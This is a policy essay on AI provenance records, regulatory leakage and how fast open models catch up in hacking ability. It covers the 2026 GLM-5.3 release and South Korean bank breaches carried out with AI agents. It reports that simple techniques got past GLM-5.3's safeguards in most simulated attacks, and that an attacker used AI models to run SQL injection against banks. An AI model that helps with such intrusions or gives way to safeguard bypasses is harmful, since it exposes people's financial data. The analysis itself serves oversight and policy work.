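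A fixed cutoff date suits models less well than cells because models become outdated much faster. Scientists still work with a cell line that an American laboratory derived in 1998, whereas Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, four months after Cursor built a product on K2.5. German scientists waited six years for a later cutoff date, but companies competing with foreign rivals would probably ask for one within months. Each extension would lead foreign developers to expect another. A date that moved automatically, for example by admitting every model once it was a year old, would be worse because developers would know in advance that their untested models would eventually qualify.

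Distillation creates another gap. A company could fine-tune an old, permitted model on answers from a new, forbidden one, and the model it started from would still satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the cut-off would also have to cover any model used to generate training data, and the importer would need records of how that data was produced. A cut-off also doesn't make the models it admits any safer, so it suits a country that objects to encouraging a development practice more than one that fears the resulting models.

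### Cosmetics and the use of forbidden tests

The EU phased out animal testing for cosmetics within its borders by 2009. It also banned the sale of products containing ingredients tested on animals, with the last exceptions ending in March 2013. Without the sales ban, companies could have moved the tests abroad. Article 18 of the Cosmetics Regulation applies the ban to tests carried out "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation", and the industry disagreed with regulators about which tests that phrase covered.

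Some companies had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that they could sell cosmetics in China and Japan. Their trade association, the European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, asked an English court whether they could also sell products with those ingredients in Britain, then an EU member. It argued that the companies had run the tests to comply with Chinese and Japanese law, not European law. The court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in September 2016 (case C-592/14).

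The judges decided that the ban can apply if a company uses animal test results to show that a product is safe enough for the European market, regardless of where or why the tests were done. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid the ban by testing elsewhere. But a company can test an ingredient on animals for another market and still sell it in Europe, as long as it proves the product's safety there in some other way.

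The ruling makes the ban fairly easy to check, because inspectors can look for animal data in the safety report that every cosmetic on the European market must already have. The seller keeps this report in a file for the authorities, together with details of any animal tests by the manufacturer or its suppliers, including tests for foreign regulators. Listing a test in the file does not by itself trigger the ban, so an honest company has less reason to hide one. A company could still leave a test out, and the inspector might never find out.

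Other laws can also conflict with provenance requirements. The EU's general chemicals law sometimes requires animal tests. In 2023 the EU's General Court upheld decisions requiring the company Symrise to run them on two sunscreen ingredients, even though it had registered the ingredients only for use in cosmetics. A country could make the same mistake with AI if its copyright law required developers to delete training data that its safety law required them to keep for inspection.

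A marketing ban for AI would work much as it does for cosmetics, by stopping developers from using the results of forbidden experiments to satisfy domestic rules. Suppose a country forbids developers to test how persuasive a model is on people who haven't agreed to take part. If a developer ran such a test abroad and submitted the results to show that its model is safe, the regulator could refuse to consider them, and the developer could repeat the experiment with volunteers.

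This approach would fail if the forbidden practice had produced the model itself. A cosmetics company can leave the animal tests out of its safety report and sell the same cream, but a developer that trained a model on stolen medical records can't sell the same model without benefiting from those records. Lawmakers could go further than the Court did and ban any model that had ever benefited from a forbidden practice. They would then have to trace all its base models, teacher models and training data, and decide whether one stolen record among billions of documents was enough to ban it.

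### What an AI provenance record could contain

All three designs depend on facts that examining a finished model doesn't reveal, so a provenance requirement for AI would first have to create a record. A useful record would name the base model and its exact version, any models used to teach or grade the new one, and the sources of its synthetic data. It would also list the safety tests that earlier developers ran, the version they tested, and the results. Each company would report its own work and attach the record of the model it started from.

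Cryptography can protect these records against later changes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different string. For the nth model in a chain, the record Rₙ would contain

Rₙ = [h(Wₙ), h(Rₙ₋₁), Cₙ]

where h is the hash function, Wₙ is the model's weights, Rₙ₋₁ is the record of the model it was built on, and Cₙ is the developer's list of claims. The developer then signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use a matching public key to check who signed it.

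In the Composer case, Moonshot would have signed a record for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's record for Composer 2 would have contained the hash of Moonshot's record and a description of Cursor's own training. A customer could then have confirmed that the product was based on Kimi, and that Moonshot had not changed its claims since. If a company merged two models, its record would include the hashes of both models' records.

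A signature proves who made a claim, but the claim may still be false. If Moonshot had trained Kimi on answers from fraudulent Claude accounts, it could have signed a record that omitted those answers. An AI regulator would therefore need something like the FDA's site visits. In 2023, the researchers Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that developers keep their training data and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. An inspector could pick a few intervals, repeat the training in each, and check that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but the inspector needs access to the data and the code, which most developers guard closely.

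### Existing forms of documentation

Developers already use several kinds of record, and each has some of these items.

| Item | EU training-data summary | Model card | AI bill of materials | Model signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Required if the model modifies another | Optional | Can be listed | Not covered |
| Teachers | Required for marketed general-purpose models that wrote synthetic data | Optional | Can be listed | Not covered |
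| Synthetic data | Required in outline | Optional | Can be listed | Not covered |
| Safety tests upstream | Not covered | Optional | Can be listed | Not covered |
| Protection against changes | None | None | Hashes, if the supplier adds them | Yes |

The European summary is the only one of the four that the law requires. The Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Developers must describe their main sources of data and name the websites that contributed most, usually the top 10% by the amount of content taken. An importer can learn more from the summary about the data than about safety. The documentation that covers tests is separate and not public.

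Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short public documents on how well a model performs, for whom and in which uses. They are now the usual way to describe a model on Hugging Face, where a tag can name the base model and show whether the new model is a fine-tuned, merged or compressed version of it. Developers write the cards themselves and can leave most parts blank.

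Programmers have long used machine-readable bills of materials to find products that contain a library with a security flaw. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added entries for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024 respectively. Bills of materials suit the House chairmen's proposal best, because a company could search thousands of products for Kimi at once, provided their developers had recorded which models they used.

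Signing lets an importer check only whether someone has altered a file since the developer released it. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models. Signing protects an importer from a tampered copy, but not from a flaw already in the model when the developer signed it.

The four fit together reasonably well. A law could require each developer to sign a bill of materials that includes the fields of the European summary and the results of safety tests. The hard part would be getting developers to answer completely and truthfully.

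### How complete the records are

Voluntary records leave a lot out. In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. More than half of the models on the site had no card, although the most downloaded models usually had one. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the evaluation and limitations sections were among those they most often skipped. An importer is more likely to find out what a model can do than what might go wrong with it.

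Records also get worse as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among nearly two million models on Hugging Face. Further down the tree, model cards became shorter and used template text more often. Licences also tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the original terms. A company that reads only the last licence may therefore think it has permissions that the first developer never gave.

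Training data has similar problems. Longpre and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one. A licence is one of the simplest facts about a dataset, so the people who assembled the dataset are much less likely to have recorded which model wrote each answer.

These studies can count blank fields, but a completed field may still be wrong, as with the mislabelled Pythia model that Kuditipudi and colleagues identified. The studies also miss undeclared relationships. Researchers could estimate how many there are by comparing the weights of a random sample of untagged models with those of popular base models.

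Even if developers record most links between models correctly, the record of a long chain is likely to contain an error. If they correctly record 80% of links, and errors are independent, the chance that a chain of four links is recorded correctly throughout is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Developers would have to record nearly 95% of links correctly for 80% of such chains to have a complete history.

### Honest ignorance

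Many importers would have to answer "unknown" to some questions. A developer who trained on recent web pages can't name every model that generated text in them, and one who bought a dataset may have to rely on the seller's word. A law that banned every model with an unknown entry would ban nearly all models, including most American ones, but accepting "unknown" without consequences would give companies a reason not to ask where their data came from.

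The FDA's waiver rule suggests a middle course. A company that could not answer a provenance question would have to explain how it had tried to find out and offer other evidence. If the teacher model is unknown, this evidence could be extra tests for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviors. The tests should cost more than keeping a simple record, so that a company with the answer would prefer to give it. They can't replace missing facts about consent, though.

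The law could also require less detail where provenance matters less. A company should always know which base model's weights it downloaded and which teacher model it paid to use for generating a million answers, so it has little excuse for listing either as "unknown". For stray model-written text from the web, a general statement should be enough.

### False declarations

A dishonest company will compare what it saves by lying with what it risks. If a false declaration saves an amount G and the regulator detects it with probability p, a fine F outweighs the gain only if

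F > G / p

In 2008, the FDA inspected 0.7% of foreign trial sites. If a regulator checked provenance declarations at that rate, and every inspection of a false declaration exposed it, the fine would have to be about 143 times the gain to deter lying. A company that saved $1 million by lying would have to face a fine of over $143 million, which many small companies could not pay. If the regulator could detect 95% of false declarations, a fine of about $1.05 million would be enough.

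Moderate fines could therefore deter lies about a base model, because a regulator can reliably detect such lies from the weights. Lies about teacher models are harder to catch, so a regulator would have to depend more on account records, whistleblowers and inspections of training files.

A company that repeats its supplier's lie in good faith should face a lighter penalty than the supplier. But a foreign supplier may be beyond the law's reach, as is often the case under the AI Act. The law could instead require the importer to stop selling the model once it learns of the lie, much as makers of generic drugs had to stop selling them when Synapse's studies turned out to be unreliable.

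### Costs for small firms

A large laboratory can assign staff to documentation and would already have much of the record on file. A ten-person start-up that fine-tunes Qwen for dentists would have more trouble. It could name its base model in a minute, but asking Alibaba for test results and waiting for a reply could take longer than the fine-tuning.

The cost falls greatly if developers can share records. If Alibaba published a signed record for each version of Qwen, every company that adapts the model could cite that record and document only the new training. If Alibaba refused, an American hosting company or a government body such as CAISI could test the popular versions once and publish the results. This would save thousands of small firms from running the same tests, though it would not recover the training history.

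Lawmakers can also limit who has to comply. The European template already allows small companies to list fewer websites. A provenance law could exempt research, private experiments and models with little ability to do harm, and let a company that only builds an app on someone else's model pass on its supplier's record. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a single person can publish a dangerous model. A large company could also buy its model from an exempt supplier, and the record would be lost.

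### What trade law allows

World trade rules generally forbid countries from treating imported goods worse than similar domestic ones. Older panels were therefore sceptical of rules about production methods, but later rulings left more room for them. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way it was applied, partly because the United States expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The United States then revised the rule to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the new version survived a challenge in 2001.

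That result also favours equivalence for AI. A country would be in a weaker position if it required foreign developers to follow its own testing procedure in every detail than if it accepted other procedures that gave as much protection. In 2014 the Appellate Body agreed that the EU could ban seal products to protect public morals, but found that its exception for hunts by indigenous communities discriminated in practice. A provenance requirement that excused domestic laboratories, or a few friendly countries, would invite the same objection. A rule against Chinese models as such would probably need to rely on the national security exception.

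These rulings may not apply to a downloaded model, because they concern goods and governments have never settled whether software delivered over the internet is a good, a service or something else. Rules on services depend more on what each country has promised in a particular sector. Some newer agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of import, although regulators may request it for a specific investigation. Requiring every importer to hand over training code could breach such an agreement, but requiring a signed declaration probably would not.

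The closest precedent for a duty to declare provenance is a dispute over tuna labels. The United States let sellers use a "dolphin-safe" label only if they could document how the fish had been caught, and Mexico complained in 2008 that the conditions discriminated against its fleet. The United States lost several rounds before winning in 2018, after it had changed the rules so that the documentation required for each fishery matched the risk to dolphins there. An AI law based on the same principle would require a full history for a model that can find security holes in a network, and much less for one that sorts support calls.

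Enforcement of these limits is weak. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when it no longer had enough judges, and a country that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing to it. A government with a large market could therefore impose a discriminatory provenance rule and face retaliation from trading partners long before a binding ruling.

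## Whether strict rules still reduce risk when others are laxer

A country that enforces its provenance rules perfectly may be no safer if the risky work moves abroad. Climate economists call the equivalent problem carbon leakage. When one country taxes emissions, some of its steel production may move to countries without a tax, and the emissions move with it.

### The leakage ratio

Economists measure carbon leakage by dividing the extra emissions abroad by the reduction at home. The same ratio works for AI if risk takes the place of emissions:

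L = ΔF / ΔH

Here L = ΔF/ΔH, where ΔH is how much a rule reduces risk at home and ΔF is how much it increases risk abroad. The world's total risk falls by ΔH × (1 − L). If L is 0, total risk falls by the full ΔH. If L is 1, the rule only moves risk abroad, and if L is above 1, it increases total risk.

Most climate models put carbon leakage somewhere between 5% and 20%. In 2005 the economist Mustafa Babiker calculated that it could reach 130% if heavy industry relocated on a large scale, so a ratio above 1 is possible but unusual. AI has no comparable estimates, partly because risk has no natural unit like a tonne of carbon. Training runs are countable, but one run can be far more dangerous than another. If a rule stops n risky runs at home, foreign developers start m extra ones, and each of those carries r times the risk of a run at home, then

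L = (m / n) × r

Suppose a rule makes domestic laboratories give up ten untested training runs. Foreign developers start three extra runs to win their customers, and each is as risky as a domestic run. These runs offset 30% of the risk reduction (L = 0.3), so 70% of it remains. If foreign developers instead start six extra runs and publish the weights, making each run twice as risky, L is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Total risk then rises, even though there are four fewer untested runs worldwide.

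Leakage includes only the activity that strict rules cause elsewhere. If a foreign laboratory would have trained its model anyway, the rule failed to prevent the danger but did not cause it. Most of the evidence below shows that lax developers exist and are catching up, but very little of it shows that strict rules elsewhere led them to do more.

Several things would keep L low. Foreign developers who are short of chips can't train more models when their American rivals train fewer, and those who learn from American models would have less to learn from. Some foreign developers may also copy the stricter practice. When Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it promised to give only verified users access to the model's most sensitive hacking functions. Baptista and Chen noticed that the wording of this promise echoed Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had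 given selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model. If Anthropic's example caused Z.AI's delay, ΔF was negative in this case, though similar wording is weak evidence that it did.

L rises when customers can switch easily to a foreign model that is nearly as good. On June 12, 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for everyone, as Khawam recounts. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 four days later, giving customers who had lost access a capable model to download. Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar worry that people who defend computer networks may have to choose between American models that are expensive or restricted and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026).

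### How far open models trail closed ones

A restriction on a closed model protects people from the model's abilities only until an open model has them too. Testers estimate how long open models take to catch up by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model whose results an open one matches, and comparing the two release dates. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart, AISI, published estimates in 2026.

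| Tester | Open model | Abilities tested | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | None singled out | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

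The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and AISI found the same lag at all four difficulty levels it tested. The lag in hacking is shorter than the lag in overall ability, and it has shrunk. AISI's 2025 tests put it at 6 to 10 months, while The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* puts it at 4 to 7 months now.

The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep rated GLM-5.2 higher than the governments did. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), they found it about level with the leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Those tasks are only part of hacking, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the governments'.

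Open models also lag in dangerous abilities other than hacking. When Anthropic tested models on simulated intelligence work and weapons development, the open ones usually performed between its mid-sized Sonnet and its Mythos-class models. Anthropic considered many of the open models capable enough to be a concern.

These estimates compare release dates, so they leave out unreleased models. They also describe only the past, and AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There was a partial answer for Mythos Preview within weeks.

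### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

A software vulnerability is a flaw, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. A serious attack often needs several exploits used in the right order. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Mythos Preview could both write the exploits and combine them into a complete attack. This was a main reason Anthropic restricted the model when announcing it in April 2026.

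Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment, published on September 17, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on September 29, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help.

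The safeguards were much weaker than the abilities. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in this result, but CAISI had found much the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

The House Homeland Security Committee report concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. The tests support that, since GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But American models had improved in the meantime, so the tests don't show that the gap has closed. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.AI's own comparison with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced in June. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%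 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

Open models are also improving quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month before GLM-5.3, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing. That was higher than GLM-5.2's score, though CAISI and Z.AI may have run the test differently.

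### What defenders can do with a few months

Anthropic used the delay to let defenders use its model first. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a model of similar ability.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the fix every h months, the share still exposed after t months is

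(1/2)^(t / h)

Suppose the share of systems still exposed halves every two months. Cutting the lag from eight months to four then raises that share from about 6% to 25%. The real situation is probably worse, because patching can't start until a fix exists, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

Open models also help defenders. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects along with GLM-5.3, according to eWeek, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model could be useful to people securing their own systems. A small company that Anthropic would never have invited into Glasswing can download the model. But an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, so attackers keep an advantage even when both sides have the same model.

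A head start also helps more with widely shared software than with software built for one organisation. Thousands of organisations use the same operating systems and browsers, so one fix protects them all, but usually only a bank can test and repair its own website.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The House chairmen cite the breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 as an early warning about Chinese models. Other sources confirm the main facts but complicate that lesson.

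*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported on October 6 that the breaches had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. By October 22, regulators had confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, with about 100,000 people affected, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). The number of customers affected varied widely, from about 25,000 at Shinhan Bank to 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Shinhan's attacker got names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

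The best account of the method is *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) by the American security company CrowdStrike, which traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that has AI models probe a network for weaknesses. According to the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the main model was DeepSeek's v4.1-flash, and the attacker added GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, which ran through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

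A rule against Chinese models would therefore have missed some of the attacker's tools. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but it has not linked the attacks to any known group. The attacker seems, from the records, to be fairly new to this kind of crime, having asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and, in another session, for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher.

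Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, told Moon that AI had done "all of it" for this relatively unskilled attacker. It found weak points in websites and carried out SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for ordinary text. Programmers have known how to prevent that for more than twenty years. The attacker got in through side systems, such as a loan enquiry service for brokers and a mobile tool for employees. Meyers said the attacks succeeded because those systems were poorly secured, and that banks which tested only their central systems had left the rest exposed. His company sells security services, but his explanation is consistent with the use of such an old and preventable attack.

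The lag between open and closed models hardly matters for an attack like this one. If a bank has left an old kind of flaw open, an attacker doesn't need a model that can build new exploits, so a cheaper, weaker one will do. The case shows that poorly guarded models can help people carry out attacks they could not have managed themselves. It isn't a case of leakage, though, as nothing suggests that strict rules elsewhere led DeepSeek to publish its weights.

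### Whether the leader sets the pace

Pessimists usually assume that lax developers advance at their own speed, whatever the strict ones do. If the followers learn mainly from the leader's outputs, though, a leader that delays a release delays them too. As a rough approximation, if a share s of a follower's progress depends on access to the leader's models, and the leader waits d months longer, the follower falls back by

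s × d

A six-month delay by the leader would delay a follower by nearly five months if s is 0.8, but by little more than one month if s is 0.2. If s is above 0, the leader's restraint reduces risk abroad as well as at home, which lowers the leakage ratio and could make it negative.

When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude, it said their advances depended "in significant part" on American models. The House chairmen made a similar finding about Chinese progress in general. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which shows that it was eager for the latest outputs but doesn't show how much it gained from them. Graphistry's researchers suggested, without proof, that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond when Axios asked about this.

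Other evidence points to a smaller share. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes tests of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.AI model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. In ten simulated break-ins, the models had to find and exploit vulnerabilities the testers had already found, including one that had let the testers take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, so a follower can surpass the leader's ability.

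GLM-5.3 is a harder case for the dependence argument. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.AI had little chance to collect its answers at scale, yet GLM-5.3 reached similar abilities within months. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. Z.AI may still have used distillation, because post-training is the stage at which a developer would use another model's answers, and it could have taken them from other American models on public sale. Either way, restricting access to the most dangerous model didn't stop another developer from soon reaching similar abilities.

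The evidence best fits the view that followers depend partly on leading laboratories' models, though nobody has measured how much. Even if they depend heavily, a single strict laboratory would have limited influence, because a follower can learn from whichever leading model is easiest to access. If Anthropic holds back a model and OpenAI sells one of similar ability, Moonshot loses little. Followers would slow much more if all the leading laboratories held back.

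### What laboratory safety frameworks cover

Laboratories face the same problem as countries and address it in their safety frameworks. These published policies list the dangerous abilities a laboratory will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic wrote their frameworks for models they develop themselves. OpenAI's also covers distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable. All four focus on what a finished model can do, so a laboratory that trained a model on Kimi's answers would still have to test it. But the laboratory would not have to find out which models generated its training data, and a test might miss a behavior that nobody thought to look for.

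The larger gap is among companies that build on other people's models. Anysphere's comparison of base models for Composer 2 did not cover safety, and a company that imports a model may not have to publish a safety framework under California law if its compute or revenue is below the threshold.

The four policies differ more on what happens when a rival releases something dangerous without comparable protection.

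| Framework | What a rival's release can change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards | It must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to severe risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Mainly concerns measures that do little good unless most developers take them |
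| Meta, February 2025 | Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release can lower the rating | No separate procedure for rivals |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, not promises that Anthropic makes alone | Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models |

All of these rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds when similar ones already exist. This is a sensible way to judge a single decision but misleading for a series of them. If five laboratories each relax their safeguards because doing so adds only 2% to the existing risk, together they add about 10%. Each can also cite the others as its reason. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits how far this can go, but OpenAI could still meet it while weakening its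 safeguards in several small steps.

GLM-5.3 was the kind of release these clauses describe, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still required organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, whereas Z.AI restricted GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to keep the requirement. Mythos 5 completed almost twice as many attack tasks as GLM-5.3, so an attacker who already had GLM-5.3 would still have gained a great deal from Mythos 5.

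### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

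Anthropic's reason was essentially leakage. Its policy argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were moving fast.

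Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read an early draft and found the change understandable, but he took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He also worried that without a fixed line that forces a stop, danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm. Another objection is that the promise mattered most when it was hardest to keep. A commitment that applies only while competitors behave well gives them no reason to believe that anyone will stop first.

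In the same week, Anthropic said that its Chinese rivals' progress depended significantly on American models. If so, a pause by the leaders would also slow the followers, which weakens the case against pausing. The two positions are compatible only because Anthropic isn't the sole leader. If it paused alone, OpenAI and Google could continue, and Chinese laboratories could learn from their models. The argument therefore justifies refusing to pause alone, but is also a reason to seek a pause that all the leading laboratories would join.

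### What strict rules can still reach

A strict European rule can make the models a developer sells everywhere safer, if the developer wants European customers and keeping two versions of a model costs more than making one safe version. The European Union also uses access to its market to limit carbon leakage, by charging importers of steel and cement for the emissions from producing them. Restricting market access doesn't put pressure on a developer that only gives away weights, because it has no sales to lose, or on criminals who download those weights, because they aren't selling anything in Europe.

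Governments can also require companies to test the models they use, add filters and record which version they run, regardless of who made the model. The same approach can protect likely victims. A duty to test every system connected to a bank's customer data, including those for brokers and employees, might have prevented much of the damage in South Korea. But a person who runs a model privately to attack others is both its operator and its only user, and will ignore any duty to add filters.

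Strict rules can protect local people even when leakage is high. A rule that keeps a dangerous medical chatbot away from patients in France protects those patients, whatever happens elsewhere. In the earlier example with a leakage ratio of 1.2, a rule removed 10 units of risk at home and added 12 abroad. If only a tenth of the foreign risk falls on people in the home country, they are better off by 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 units. The rest of the world is worse off by 10.8, which a government should count against the rule even if its own voters don't. This protection fails for risks that cross borders easily. Smalley reports that the South Korean attacks came through addresses in at least 12 countries. A pathogen would also spread across borders, wherever it was designed.

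Of these replies, only an agreement between states is meant to reduce the risky work abroad directly. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with leakage by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. A similar treaty on AI could cover the largest training runs, because they need many thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors can visit. Few countries can train such models, so even an agreement among a handful of them could slow the arrival of the next model like GLM-5.3.

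It could not recall the current one. At 4 bits each, GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights take up about 160 gigabytes. They fit on an ordinary external drive, and a few data-centre graphics cards can run the model. Once an attacker has a copy, the only protection left is to fix the systems the model might be used to attack.
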